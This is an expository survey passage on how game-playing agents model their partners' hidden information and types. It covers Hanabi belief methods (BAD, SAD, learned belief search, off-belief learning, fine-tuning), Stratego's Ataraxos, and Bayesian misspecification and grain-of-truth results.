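People do use this tactic. Fukushima and Puphal (2026), in *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions in Humans and AI*, studied two-player games from an online community that teaches its conventions. They looked at 193 plays of a card that no hint had ever pointed to, each made immediately after a colour hint about a different card. Based on the hints and card counts, 69.6% of these plays should have failed, but only 5.7% did.

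### When a literal belief is calibrated

*The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) proves that a belief based only on hints and card counts is calibrated on average if the shuffle is fair, the player relies only on the record of the game, and the partner's choices reveal nothing beyond their literal content. Even a partner who picks at random among the legal hints slightly violates the last condition, because a hint must match at least one card and the number of legal hints therefore depends on the hand. In simulations, this changed the failure rate by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points.

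Real partners usually break the condition by much more. Fukushima and colleagues used hints and card counts to calculate the exact probability that each play would fail, then compared it with what happened. In some of the games, people played with one of three programs. Two, called Full and Intentional, choose hints by reasoning about the action they want the person to take. The third, Outer, gives informative hints without such reasoning.

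| Who played the cards, and with whom | Predicted failures | Actual failures |
|---|---|---|
| People with other people | 31.4% | 5.3% |
| People with Full | 38.5% | 14.4% |
| People with Intentional | 37.9% | 17.6% |
| People with Outer | 40.6% | 34.4% |
| Rule-based programs with each other | 8.0% | 8.6% |

The predictions are similar for the three programs, but people failed more than twice as often with Outer as with Full. The program was drawn at random for each game, and the difference also appeared when Fukushima and colleagues compared games that the same people played with different programs. So the probability that a card is playable depends on who gave the hints, even when the hints' literal content is equally informative. A partner who prefers to hint playable cards can produce these differences without an agreed convention. With or without a convention, the literal belief is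 too pessimistic because it ignores the partner's type.

Cards that no hint had pointed to show the opposite error. When people played such cards with a human partner, the predicted failure rate was 68.5% and the actual rate was 22.3%. With a program as partner, the predicted rate was 72.2% and the actual rate 84.3%. The people may have seen meaning in the program's actions that wasn't there, as BAD would with a random partner. Fukushima and colleagues point out that a failure rate above the prediction doesn't prove this by itself.

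A convention between learned agents can add a lot of information to a hint. In off-belief learning, a method by Hu and colleagues, the first agent learns to read past actions only literally, and each later agent learns to read them as if the previous agent had chosen them. Fukushima and Puphal examined plays made immediately after a colour hint about the card. Based on the hints and card counts alone, 41.1% of these plays by the fifth agent should have failed, but only 0.8% did. For the first agent, the gap was only one percentage point. The later agents had learned to use a colour hint as a sign that the card was playable.

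### The Simplified Action Decoder

BAD needs an explicit public belief, thousands of sampled hands per update and detailed knowledge of the game's rules. Its training also used a population of 30 agents and 16.3 billion steps. *Simplified Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Foerster, 2019) dropped the explicit public belief, the sampling and the population. Its method, SAD, uses a recurrent network that chooses actions directly from the history. The network still receives the basic belief from hints and card counts as an input, but it has to learn any inferences from conventions.

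SAD also keeps BAD's idea that players should interpret an action without the noise of exploration. In ordinary training, an agent takes its *greedy* action, the one with the highest estimated value, with probability 1 − ε, and otherwise picks one of the n actions at random. The correct update is then

b′(x) ∝ b(x) × ( (1 − ε) × 1[ g(x) = a ] + ε / n )

where g(x) is the greedy action for hand x. The term ε / n is the same for every hand, so it pulls the belief back towards what it was before the action. In the red-hint example, with 20 actions and ε = 0.5, the correct belief that the card is playable would be 0.90 instead of 1. With ε = 1 it would stay at 0.3.

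BAD avoids this noise by exploring with whole maps. SAD uses a simpler method in which each agent outputs two actions during training. The game executes the exploratory action, and the partner receives the greedy one as an extra input on the next turn. After training, the agents stop exploring, so the two actions are identical and the partner doesn't need the extra input. In a small test game where players could earn 8 points without communicating and 10 with a good convention, giving the partner the greedy action raised a simple learner's average score from about 9.5 to 9.97.

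In two-player Hanabi, the best SAD agent averaged 24.08 points under the published rules, compared with BAD's 23.92, but BAD played more perfect games, 58.6% against 56.1%. The comparison slightly favours SAD because BAD had trained under the more generous scoring. SAD needed much less computation and worked with up to five players, whereas Foerster and colleagues tested BAD only with two.

SAD still relies on the assumption about the partner. All agents in a SAD game share one set of network weights during training, so the network learns to interpret actions as if a copy of itself had chosen them. This assumption is explicit in BAD's formula, but in SAD it exists only in the weights, like the priors of the recurrent classifiers described earlier. The twelve Hanabi agents whose scores fell sharply in cross-play all used SAD.

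SAD's belief is also harder to test because the network doesn't output one. Hu and Foerster expect that its hidden state doesn't represent the exact belief. They optionally train the network to predict hidden properties of the game as well as the values of actions. The extra training improved results with two players but worsened them with three to five. These predictions show some of the network's inferences, as do the learned models of hidden cards in the next section.

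## Learned models of hidden cards and their errors on unfamiliar play

A program that plans ahead in Hanabi needs complete hands to simulate, and SAD's recurrent network doesn't output any. BAD keeps a separate distribution for each card, which ignores the dependence between cards, and computing an exact belief takes too much time and memory when many hands are possible. Another option is to train a network to predict the hidden cards from a player's history. The network's probabilities are easy to check against the true cards, but it learns them from the games of particular players.

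### Predicting the hand card by card

Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, trained such a network for Hanabi. A recurrent encoder turns the player's history h into a vector. A second recurrent network then predicts the player's own cards from the oldest to the newest, taking each card as an input before it predicts the next. The probability of a hand with cards c₁ to cₙ is

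q(c₁, …, cₙ | h) = q(c₁ | h) × q(c₂ | c₁, h) × … × q(cₙ | c₁, …, cₙ₋₁, h)

To sample a hand, the program draws the first card, feeds it back into the network, draws the second, and so on. This lets the network represent dependence between cards. In the earlier example where exactly one of two cards is playable, it can give the first card a 0.5 chance of being playable, then give the second a chance of 0 or 1 depending on the first draw.

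The network trains on simulated games in which one fixed policy controls every player. The simulator records the true hand, so the network can train on log loss. It also generates new games throughout training, so the network cannot memorise a finite set. The loss is lowest when the network returns the exact posterior over hands under that policy, by the argument given earlier for type classifiers.

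A network trained to predict hidden cards can go wrong in two ways when the players change. The first is covariate shift, in which the players reach histories that were rare in training. More training data from those histories can fix this. The second is concept shift, in which the correct belief changes because the partner follows a different policy. Fixing this requires knowing something about the new policy.

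### Search with a learned belief

Hu and colleagues used the network for search. All players start with an agreed policy, called the blueprint. On its turn, the searching player samples hands from its belief, tries each legal move with those hands, and simulates the following moves with the blueprint. It departs from the blueprint only if another move looks better by more than 0.05 points. An earlier method, SPARTA, does the same with an exact belief, so it has to check after every move which possible hands are consistent with the blueprint.

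The table shows average scores in two-player Hanabi for two blueprints, one trained for an hour and the other for 20 hours.

| Method | Weak blueprint | Strong blueprint | Time per game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blueprint alone | 15.38 | 24.08 | under 1 s |
| Learned belief, 1 step ahead | 17.99 | 24.26 | 6 s |
| Learned belief, 16 steps ahead | 19.27 | 24.48 | 47 s |
| Exact belief, to the end of the game | 19.53 | 24.52 | 215 s |

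Averaged over these two blueprints and a third trained for five hours, looking 16 steps ahead with the learned belief kept 91% of the benefit of exact search and was 4.6 times faster. Looking one step ahead kept 55% and was 35.8 times faster. With seven cards per hand, SPARTA ran out of memory, while search with the learned belief raised the score from 23.67 to 24.26.

These scores are only indirect evidence about the belief, since the same network produced both the 55% and the 91%. Hu and colleagues also measured log loss per card over 1,000 games. The learned belief did considerably better than one based on hints and card counts, but worse than the exact belief, especially late in the game. The blueprint played these games, so the learned belief is worse than the exact one even without distribution shift.

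Search itself seems to cause covariate shift. With the strong blueprint, simulating to the end of the game scored 24.42, slightly lower than the 24.48 from stopping after 16 steps. Hu and colleagues suspect that longer simulations lead players into situations the blueprint rarely reached, where the belief is less accurate. In support, they report that the network failed to produce enough possible hands in 0.1% of games with full simulations, compared with 0.0083% with shorter ones.

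When both players searched, the score fell from 24.48 to 24.34 because each player computed its beliefs as if the other were still following the blueprint. This is concept shift, and it occurred even though both players had the same blueprint and search method.

### Off-belief learning

Search with a learned belief works only if the partner's policy is known. Off-belief learning instead trains agents whose interpretation of past moves doesn't depend on what their partners happen to do. It starts with a fixed policy π₀ and trains a new policy π₁ to choose the best move on the assumption that π₀ made all past moves and π₁ will make all future ones. The value of a history h is therefore

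V(h) = Σ b₀(x | h) × V₁(x, h)

where the sum runs over hidden states x. Here b₀ is the belief that would be correct if π₀ had made every move so far, and V₁ is the expected future score if everyone follows π₁ from now on.

If π₀ picks moves at random, b₀ contains essentially only grounded information, and π₁ is the level-1 agent. Replacing π₀ with the level-1 agent gives the level-2 agent, and so on.

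Hu and colleagues illustrate the effect with a small game. Alice sees whether a pet is a cat or a dog, and Bob has to guess. A correct guess earns the team 10 points and a wrong one loses 10. Alice can signal with a lamp without losing points, or give up 5 points to remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet. Either player can also end the game for a small reward.

Agents trained in self-play use the lamp as a code and earn 10 points. But about half of the training runs produce the opposite code, so mixed pairs often lose 10 points. With off-belief learning, Bob treats the lamp as if a random player had switched it on, so he learns nothing from it. Alice therefore removes the barrier, and every pair earns 5 points.

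Hu and colleagues prove that the method has a unique solution for a given π₀ and a given amount of randomness in choosing moves. Independent training runs should therefore arrive at the same policy, apart from training errors. Their results in two-player Hanabi support this:

| Agent | Self-play | Cross-play | With rank-hint partner | With human-imitating partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAD | 23.97 | 2.52 | 7.29 | 0.83 |
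| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 22.81 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 10.83 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 14.46 | 16.76 |

The rank-hint partner is one of the Other-Play agents, which explains why Other-Play scores high with it. The human-imitating partner learned from games played on an online platform.

Even a perfect b₀ would not be calibrated for these partners, because it describes the hands that would occur if π₀ had made the moves. A level-1 agent paired with people who prefer to hint playable cards would underestimate how often hinted cards are playable, as the literal beliefs that Fukushima and colleagues tested did. This error is the tradeoff for using the same assumption in every training run of off-belief learning.

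### Why the belief model sees unfamiliar games

To train π₁, the program needs hands from b₀ for the situations that π₁ reaches. It could let π₀ play up to a certain turn and have π₁ take over, but π₀ plays randomly and would almost never reach a useful position. With 20 legal moves on each turn, random players would reproduce a particular ten-move sequence about once in ten trillion attempts.

Hu and colleagues therefore train a belief network on games played by π₀, which plays randomly, and apply it to games played by π₁, the level-1 agent. On each turn, the program samples a hand from the network, simulates the next moves as if that hand were real, and uses the result as a training target for π₁. Random players score close to zero and their games tend to be short, whereas a trained level-1 agent scores about 20 points. The network therefore has to predict hands in the middle and late stages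 of successful games after training on almost no examples of them.

At level 1, the correct belief is easy to state because it depends almost entirely on hints and card counts. It doesn't change when π₁ replaces π₀, so the change of policy is a covariate shift. The network still gets the belief wrong because it has learned to apply hints and card counts only in the kinds of games it has seen.

Cui, Hu and colleagues measured this problem in *Off-Team Learning*. They gave the team two lives instead of three, which widened the gap in game length between weak and strong players. They also removed a safeguard: the program normally checks sampled hands against the public facts, and in their set-up it used the first of ten that was possible. In the harder version, it drew only one hand and kept it even if it was impossible. The program then blanked out what the players knew about any card that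 contradicted the facts, which corrupted the training target.

In this harder version, the ordinary network produced a possible hand on about 83% of turns during level-1 training, while a network trained with Cui and colleagues' method did so on more than 99.5%.

### Training on another policy's histories

Training the belief network on π₁'s games and their true hands would not fix these errors, because the network would learn the belief for π₁ instead of π₀. Suppose π₀ hints red only if the partner's newest card is playable, which has a prior probability of 0.3, and π₁ hints red regardless of that card. After a red hint in π₁'s games, the newest card is playable 30% of the time, so the network would learn 0.3, while the correct belief for π₀ is 1.

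Cui and colleagues' method, off-team belief learning, takes the histories from π₁ but the last move from π₀:

1. The new policy π₁ plays a game, and the program takes one player's history at the current turn.
2. The program replaces that player's true hand with one sampled from the belief network.
3. In this imagined game, the old policy π₀ makes the next move.
4. The program adds the resulting history and the imagined hand to the training data.
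5. The original game continues with π₁'s own move, and the steps repeat.

In the red-hint example, about 30% of the imagined hands have a playable newest card. The policy π₀ hints red only for those hands, so the newest card is playable in every training example that ends in a red hint, and the network learns the correct probability of 1.

Training a belief network on its own samples is a form of *bootstrapping*. The distribution of hands at the start of the game is known, and if the belief is correct on one turn, the training examples for the next turn are also correct. But errors carry forward too. Suppose the network gives a card a 0.4 chance of being playable when the correct value is 0.3. If the next move is three times as likely when the card is playable, the next belief will be 0.67 instead of 0.56, even if the network learns perfectly from its examples. Cui and colleagues took half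 of their data from ordinary training games, which still have true hands rather than the network's samples.

The table shows average cross-play scores in two-life Hanabi.

| Level | Impossible hands rejected: ordinary network | Impossible hands rejected: off-team network | Impossible hands kept: ordinary network | Impossible hands kept: off-team network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20.17 | 21.05 | 16.71 | 21.15 |
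| 2 | 22.92 | 23.41 | 21.24 | 23.48 |
| 3 | 23.05 | 23.76 | 22.53 | 23.83 |

At level 1, the new training added 4.4 points when the program kept impossible hands, but only 0.9 when it rejected them. So in ordinary Hanabi, checking hands against the rules hides much of the harm from the belief model's errors. Beliefs about types can't be checked this way, because usually no rule makes a type impossible.

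Checking that sampled hands are possible is also a weaker test than checking calibration. Suppose a partner hints green for one card at the start of a game, and no other green cards are visible. The card is a green 1 with probability 0.3 and a green 5 with probability 0.1, since the deck has three green 1s and only one green 5. A network that gave all five ranks probability 0.2 would pass the check every time, even though both of these probabilities would be wrong. Cui and colleagues' rate of 99.5% therefore shows that the network follows the rules in unfamiliar games, but not that its probabilities are right. The higher scores suggest that its samples were more useful, but don't show whether this was because more of the hands were possible or because the probabilities were more accurate.

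Cui and colleagues describe their methods as heuristic approximations that don't converge to the exact solution. They also point out that the old policy has to make the imagined moves in histories produced by the new one. If those histories are too unfamiliar to the old policy, its moves become unreliable, and the method may not help. This can't happen at level 1, where the old policy is random and behaves the same way everywhere. The method's main assumption is therefore safest at level 1, which is also where the improvement is largest.

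### Familiar histories with unfamiliar partners

The policy can also face covariate shift if its partner leads it into situations it never saw in training. Cui and colleagues' second method trains the policy in games with other partners, but still treats those partners' moves as if π₀ had made them. This raised the level-5 cross-play score from 23.99 to 24.24 in ordinary three-life Hanabi with partners from neighbouring levels. Also training the belief network on the broader set of games raised the score to 24.30.

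They then tried partners outside the hierarchy of levels, with only 3,200 recorded games from each. The table gives average scores with standard errors.

| Training | With rank-hint partner | With human-imitating partner |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary off-belief learning | 14.47 ± 0.67 | 16.19 ± 0.21 |
| With the rank-hint partner's games | 15.66 ± 0.56 | 16.36 ± 0.23 |
| With the human-imitating partner's games | 14.33 ± 0.63 | 16.64 ± 0.20 |

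With the partners whose games the agent had seen, scores improved by 1.19 and 0.45 points. Each improvement is about one and a half times its standard error, which is fairly weak evidence. The drop in games that the agent caused the team to lose by running out of lives is stronger evidence. These losses fell from 1,619 to 1,208 with the rank-hint partner and from 663 to 473 with the human-imitating one. Even so, scores remained far below the 23.5 or more that these agents achieved in cross-play.

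One likely reason is that the extra games didn't teach the agent what its partner's hints meant. The policy had seen more of the relevant histories, but the concept shift remained because the belief network still came from level 3 of ordinary off-belief learning and interpreted every hint as if it came from a level-3 agent.

### Updating the belief model during play

A program can retrain its network during the game instead of preparing it for every history in advance. Sokota, Hu and colleagues (2022) call this *belief fine-tuning* in *A Fine-Tuning Approach to Belief State Modeling*. On each turn, the program samples hidden states from its current belief and simulates one step with the players' actual policies, pairing each hidden state with the observation that would follow from it. It then trains the network on those pairs and applies it to the real observation. The main experiments used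 10,000 training updates per decision.

Sokota and colleagues tested the method in three Hanabi settings. In the first, an outside observer who sees neither hand watches players who follow their trained policies. In the second, one player uses search, and in the third, both do. The table gives the average log loss per card.

| Players who search | Kind of shift | Hints and card counts | Ordinary network | After fine-tuning |
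|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | none | 2.08 | 1.67 | 1.58 |
| One | covariate | 1.73 | 1.52 | 1.39 |
| Both | covariate and concept | 2.12 | 1.81 | 1.62 |

The losses in the middle row are lower partly because that belief uses one player's private information and covers only one hand. Fine-tuning reduced the loss by 0.09, 0.13 and 0.19 respectively, so it helped most when both kinds of shift were present. The improvement without any shift resembles the amortisation gap in variational encoders, because one network has to handle every possible history and does better after specialising in the few that can occur next. In a separate test without shift, 1,000 updates reduced the loss as much as 10,000, and 100 updates gave more than half of that reduction.

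Muglich, Zintgraf and colleagues (2022), in *Generalized Beliefs for Cooperative AI*, suggest reading such a loss L as having narrowed each card down to about e^L possibilities. By this measure, fine-tuning when both players search reduces the possibilities per card from 6.1 to 5.1. This conversion can hide overconfidence. A belief that gives five cards probability 0.2 each has a loss of 1.61 and is calibrated if they are equally likely. Another belief might give one card probability 0.9 and five others 0.02 each. If the first card is correct only 60% of the time, and the true card is otherwise among the other five, this belief has almost the same loss, 1.63, even though it is badly overconfident.

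Fine-tuning also made search more reliable. In standard two-player Hanabi, the blueprint scored 24.23. When both players searched, they scored only 24.35 with the ordinary network, 24.58 with the fine-tuned network, and 24.62 with exact beliefs.

Sokota and colleagues also compared the program's estimate of the gain from search with the true gain under the exact belief. With the ordinary network, the program greatly overestimated the gain throughout the game. Its estimates were mostly accurate after fine-tuning, though somewhat too high near the end. The overestimates may arise partly because search picks the move with the highest estimated value under the belief, and so favours moves whose values are inflated by the belief's errors. A belief with modest errors on average can therefore produce large errors in the estimated values of the chosen moves.

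The method doesn't solve the problem of unfamiliar partners, because the simulation needs each player's policy. If the program has to guess that policy, fine-tuning moves the belief towards the posterior under the guessed policy, which could make a wrong belief more confident.

### One model for many conventions

Muglich and colleagues addressed concept shift by training one belief network on the games of several policies. They used a transformer that, like the recurrent network in Learned Belief Search, predicts the hand card by card. The policies were 13 SAD agents and 12 Other-Play agents. They trained each network on one, six or twelve policies from a single group and tested it on policies left out of its training.

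The networks trained on several policies predicted the cards in a new policy's games almost as well as a network trained on that policy. This is surprising for the SAD agents, which use very different conventions and averaged only 6.26 points in cross-play in this study.

The log-loss argument explains part of the result. The best possible network trained on a mixture of policies averages over them, weighting each by its posterior probability, like the observer in the earlier red-hint example who was unsure of the partner's type. It can therefore use earlier moves to identify the convention behind later hints. If no training policy matches the new partner, the network may still give weight to one that uses similar hints. Muglich and colleagues found some support for this in their networks, which tended to make better predictions for a new policy that cooperated well with at least one training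 policy. They speculate that a larger training set helps because it is more likely to contain a similar policy.

They also tested whether the belief improves cooperation. They trained agents to play with six policies, giving some agents the belief network's hidden state as an extra input, and then paired them with policies that neither the agents nor the network had seen.

| Belief network trained on | Test partners | Score without belief | Score with belief |
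|---|---|---|---|
| SAD agents | new SAD agents | 10.29 | 12.36 |
| Other-Play agents | new Other-Play agents | 17.49 | 18.30 |
| SAD agents | new Other-Play agents | 17.49 | 18.11 |

The first improvement is statistically clear, but the other two are less certain, with p-values of about 0.06 and 0.045. The last row is the hardest test for the belief network because the policies it trained on and the test partners come from different methods. However, the agent itself trained with Other-Play agents in that case, so only the belief network had to generalise across methods.

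The agent received the network's internal vector rather than its card probabilities, so it could benefit from the vector even if the probabilities were miscalibrated. A separate test used the probabilities in search. For the SAD agent without the belief input, search raised the score from 10.29 to 12.01 with a belief trained on six conventions, and to 11.32 with beliefs trained on one. The difference between 12.01 and 11.32 has a p-value of about 0.08. Search with the six-convention belief did not significantly change the score of an agent that already had the belief input.

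Training on a mixture of conventions does not always prevent overconfidence either. If a colour hint points to a playable card in all six training policies, the network can assign a high probability to the card being playable even when a seventh policy uses the hint to mark a card for discarding.

### Stratego

*Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar belief network at a much larger scale. Its program, Ataraxos, plays Stratego, a board game in which each player secretly arranges 40 pieces and the opponent must infer which piece is where. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements. A transformer predicts the opponent's hidden pieces one by one, and the program searches by simulating games from the sampled arrangements.

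Sokota and colleagues trained the network only on games between copies of the final Ataraxos policy. When the program plays against a person, the network therefore estimates the hidden pieces as if the opponent arranged and moved them as Ataraxos would. But people play differently. Players noticed that Ataraxos puts its flag in a back corner more often than they do and arranges its pieces less predictably. To help the network with unfamiliar positions, Sokota and colleagues used *dropout*, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training. This may reduce errors from covariate shift, but it gives the network no information about where people put their flags.

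They tested how much the belief helps by replacing it with one that assumes the opponent arranges and moves its pieces at random. The results are Elo ratings, where a 70-point lead corresponds to an expected score of about 60%.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 2095 | 2091–2100 |
| Search with the random-player belief | 2148 | 2108–2188 |
| Search with the learned belief | 2218 | 2177–2266 |

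The intervals for the two beliefs overlap slightly, so the learned belief probably helps, but by an uncertain amount. The test measures how useful the belief is, not how accurate or calibrated it is.

Ataraxos nevertheless beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful human Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. This doesn't show that its belief about his pieces was right, because a strategy close to equilibrium can be strong despite a wrong belief about a particular opponent. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain expected result against any opponent, whatever their type. Hanabi players have no such guarantee, because their score depends on understanding each other.

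The search also limits how far each move can depart from the trained policy. When Sokota and colleagues removed this limit, the rating fell from 2218 to 1733, well below the rating without search. They think the rating fell because the search exploited quirks of the simulated player that other opponents don't share. The limit may also keep the game closer to positions like those the belief network was trained on. In their Hanabi experiments, scores rose as more players used search, and two searching players averaged 24.65 points, but in Learned Belief Search a second searching player had lowered the score.

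## When the other agent fits none of the modelled types

An observer that applies Bayes' rule exactly to a list of types can still become confidently wrong if the other agent's true type isn't on the list. This is called *misspecification*, and it is normal when modelling people, since no short list of types describes a person exactly.

### Confidence in the closest type

Suppose another agent moves left or right at each step, and the observer considers two types. Type A moves left with probability 0.8 and type B with probability 0.3, regardless of earlier moves. Each type has a prior of 0.5. The real agent moves left with probability 0.65, so it matches neither type.

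Each left move adds ln(0.8 / 0.3), or 0.98, to the log odds of A against B, and each right move subtracts 1.25. The average change per move is 0.65 × 0.98 − 0.35 × 1.25, or about 0.2. After 200 moves, the log odds average about 40 with a standard deviation of about 15. Log odds of 6.9 correspond to a probability of 0.999, so the belief in A exceeds 0.999 in about 98% of runs. The observer then predicts left with probability 0.8.

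The evidence has made the observer's forecasts worse. At the start, the observer averaged the two types and predicted left with probability 0.55, which has an expected log loss of 0.668. Its later forecast of 0.8 has an expected log loss of 0.708, worse than a coin flip's 0.693. A belief of 0.7 in A would predict exactly 0.65, but the belief rises past 0.7 because updating by Bayes' rule here assumes that the agent is either A or B throughout.

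The average change in the log odds is a difference between two Kullback–Leibler divergences:

average change per move = KL(truth ‖ B) − KL(truth ‖ A) = 0.260 − 0.061 = 0.199

The belief concentrates on the type with the smallest divergence from the agent's true behaviour. Berk proved a general version of this in 1966, as *Performance Bounds for Parameter Estimation under Misspecified Models* (2017) recounts. His result assumes that the observations are independent and come from one fixed distribution. For the belief to settle on a single type, there must also be only one closest type, and the prior must not exclude it.

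*Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* extends the result to much larger sets of hypotheses and shows how fast the belief concentrates. Such sets need further conditions, and Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin (2013), in *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models*, give examples in which the belief can fail to concentrate on the closest hypothesis even though the prior puts some probability near it.

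Moves in a game are rarely independent, since players respond to each other. With a short list of types, the same reasoning still works if the average change in the log odds settles on one side of zero. But the closest type may then depend on what the observer does.

Suppose an agent cooperates with probability 0.7 in every round of the repeated game, and the observer considers only reciprocators and opportunists. If the observer always cooperates, the log odds that the agent is a reciprocator rise by about 0.19 per round on average. If the observer always defects, they fall by about 0.69 per round. Which type the observer settles on therefore depends on its own behavior, although the agent behaves the same way in both cases. An observer that always cooperates also expects retaliation if it defects, but this agent never retaliates.

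### Two types that fit equally badly

If the real agent goes left with probability 0.561, types A and B are equally far from the truth and the log odds average zero. Their standard deviation after 200 moves is still about 16, so in about two thirds of runs the belief in one of the types exceeds 0.999, and chance determines which one. The observer is practically certain of A after 116 or more left moves and of B after 109 or fewer, with real doubt only at the six counts in between.

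In *The good, the bad, and the ugly*, Yang and Zhu (2018) call a similar case the fair-coin paradox. One model sets a coin's probability of heads at 0.4 and another at 0.6, but the coin is fair. After 1,000 tosses, one of the models has a posterior probability above 0.99 in about 73% of data sets. After a million tosses, that share exceeds 99%. Biologists see such certainty when they infer evolutionary trees from genetic data, and Yang and Zhu suggest that misspecified models are a major cause.

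A small difference in fit doesn't remove the problem quickly. When Yang and Zhu changed the first model from 0.40 to 0.42, it became the closer one and would eventually receive nearly all the probability. But after 1,000 tosses, the worse model still had a probability above 0.99 in 14.8% of data sets. This happens only when the models err in opposite directions. If the two models are instead 0.40 and 0.42, which err in the same direction, the probability reliably concentrates on the better one.

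Oelrich, Ding and colleagues (2020), in *When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?*, found the same pattern in a well-known comparison of nine models of the economy. With the published data, one model had a probability of 0.99. To see how stable this result was, they resampled the data 1,000 times. In 35% of the resampled data sets, some model had a probability above 0.99, but five different models reached that level across those data sets.

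They also derived three causes of overconfidence for linear regression models. Each has a likely counterpart in beliefs about agents:

- **The models make very different predictions.** A list with one very aggressive driver and one very cautious one has this problem.
- **The models are flexible in different ways.** Two types with many adjustable parameters can each fit accidental patterns that the other can't.
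- **The models understate the variability of the data.** If two types go left with probabilities 0.95 and 0.05, each move changes the odds by a factor of 19. With 0.8 and 0.2, the factor is only 4.

The third cause is a particular risk when designers use trained policies as types, because these policies often act almost deterministically, unlike people.

### What type-based theory guarantees

The convergence theorem of Albrecht and colleagues, described earlier, requires the true type to be on the list with a positive prior. When this condition was met in their experiments with ten candidate types in simple matrix games, the observer often identified the true type within three to five rounds.

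The theorem builds on *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993), which proved that Bayesian players eventually predict each other accurately if their beliefs are compatible with the strategies in use. The formal condition, *absolute continuity*, requires the belief to give positive probability to every event that can really happen. A positive prior on the true strategy, often called a "grain of truth", is enough to satisfy it.

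The two-type example shows why the condition has to cover infinite sequences of moves. Types A and B both give every finite sequence a positive probability, so no move ever rules out either one. But the real agent goes left 65% of the time in the long run, and both types give that long-run frequency probability zero.

A continuous set of types can also violate absolute continuity. *Reasoning about Hypothetical Agent Behaviours and their Parameters* (2019) describes an agent that chooses one action with a fixed probability, and an observer whose prior spreads smoothly over all possible values of that probability. The prior gives each exact value probability zero, so absolute continuity fails. The observer can still learn to predict the next move accurately, because its belief narrows around the true value. Absolute continuity guarantees accurate predictions about the whole infinite future,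 which is more than most applications need.

### Nachbar's objection

A positive prior on the truth is hardest to ensure when the other agent is learning too. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) gives a simple example in which each of two players believes that the other chooses heads with some fixed but unknown probability. Both update their beliefs and choose the best response, so their choices change with what they observe. Neither player uses a fixed probability, but each remains certain that the other does, in effect assuming that the other is less sophisticated than itself.

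Adding more complex strategies to the list doesn't solve this. Nachbar (1996), in *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games*, points out that no method can predict every opponent. For any forecasting method, there is an opponent that goes right whenever the forecast for left is above 0.5 and goes left otherwise, so each forecast is wrong by at least 0.5. A player can therefore learn to predict only a restricted set of strategies, such as those below some complexity limit. But a strategy that makes full use of these predictions exceeds the limit. In the version published in 1997, Nachbar concludes that in many games each player will choose a strategy that the other was certain it would not choose.

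The proof in the 2003 paper uses the fact that every strategy has what Nachbar calls an "evil twin", an opposing strategy that would make the player regret their own once they had learned to predict the opponent. In matching pennies, the evil twin of the player who wins when the coins match is an opponent that always produces a mismatch. If a player's beliefs are broad enough to include the evil twin and good enough to learn its behaviour, the original strategy can't have been the best response to those beliefs.

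Norman (2022) replies in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games* that this demands too much. In a coordination game, an evil twin that always spoils the match also hurts itself, so a payoff-maximising opponent would not behave that way. If players only have to learn to predict opponents who play well given their own beliefs, Bayesian learning can succeed in many coordination games. The difficulty remains in games like matching pennies, where one player gains from the other's loss.

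Another reply is to construct a set of strategies that contains the best responses to beliefs about that same set. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016) does this with *reflective oracles*, hypothetical devices that answer questions about programs that can themselves consult the oracle. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) uses them to build Bayesian players that satisfy Kalai and Lehrer's condition. This shows that the condition isn't contradictory, but such players are far from anything a designer could run.

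For trained belief models, the objection matters most when the training partners are simple fixed policies and the agent later meets a partner that adapts to it. Such a partner still counts as a single type, but there may have been no partner like it in training.

### When wrong types are good enough

An observer can sometimes complete its task even if every type it considers is wrong. In an example from Albrecht and colleagues, the other agent alternates left, right, left, right, and the observer has to match its action once. The observer considers one type that always goes right and another that repeats left, right, right. Each type predicts only about half of the agent's moves correctly. But both correctly predict a move to the right on the second turn, so the observer succeeds by the second move whatever its belief.

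The observer would never succeed if the only type it modelled alternated in the opposite order, starting with right. It would always choose the wrong action while expecting to finish on the next move. Albrecht and colleagues call a list of types *critical* if it can trap the observer in this way.

They prove several guarantees for lists that are not critical. For example, if the observer only takes actions that it might also have taken knowing the true types, it is as likely to eventually complete the task as if it had known them, provided it doesn't favour faster completion. The strongest guarantee is that it is also equally likely to finish within any given number of steps. This holds if the games under the true and the assumed types are *bisimilar*, meaning that their states can be matched so that the probabilities of moving between matched groups of states are the same.

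Software can check for bisimilarity only if the designer supplies the true types. The check can therefore show that a list of types is adequate for agents the designer has thought of, but not for one the designer did not anticipate.

### Strangers in a learned latent space

A network with a continuous latent type isn't limited to a short list of types. Suppose a decoder represents type B at z = −1 and type A at z = 1, and the log odds of going left increase linearly between them. At z = 0.31, the decoder predicts left with probability 0.65. If an agent went left 65% of the time and the encoder returned a narrow belief around this point after 200 moves, the prediction would be both confident and accurate, even if no such agent had appeared in training.

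Training on A and B alone does not push the encoder to do this. After 200 moves, nearly all training histories contain about 160 or about 60 left moves. The real agent makes about 130, more than five standard deviations below A's mean. The training loss hardly constrains the encoder's output for such a history. The encoder might interpolate, or it might return the vector for type A, as the exact posterior over the two types would. In the second case, the encoder represents the real agent as type A even though the latent space has a suitable point for it.

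Interpolation also works only if the stranger's behaviour lies between known behaviours in a way the decoder can represent. Suppose one known type copies the observer's last move and the other does the opposite. Halfway between them, the decoder might predict random moves. If the observer's own moves are random and the decoder's input includes only the last one, an agent that copies the observer's move from two rounds ago would be indistinguishable from an agent that moves at random. The network could then be well calibrated for single moves but miss a pattern that would make the agent fully predictable.

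Training on many intermediate types would make interpolation more likely, for the same reason that a longer list helps an exact observer.

### Richer type sets

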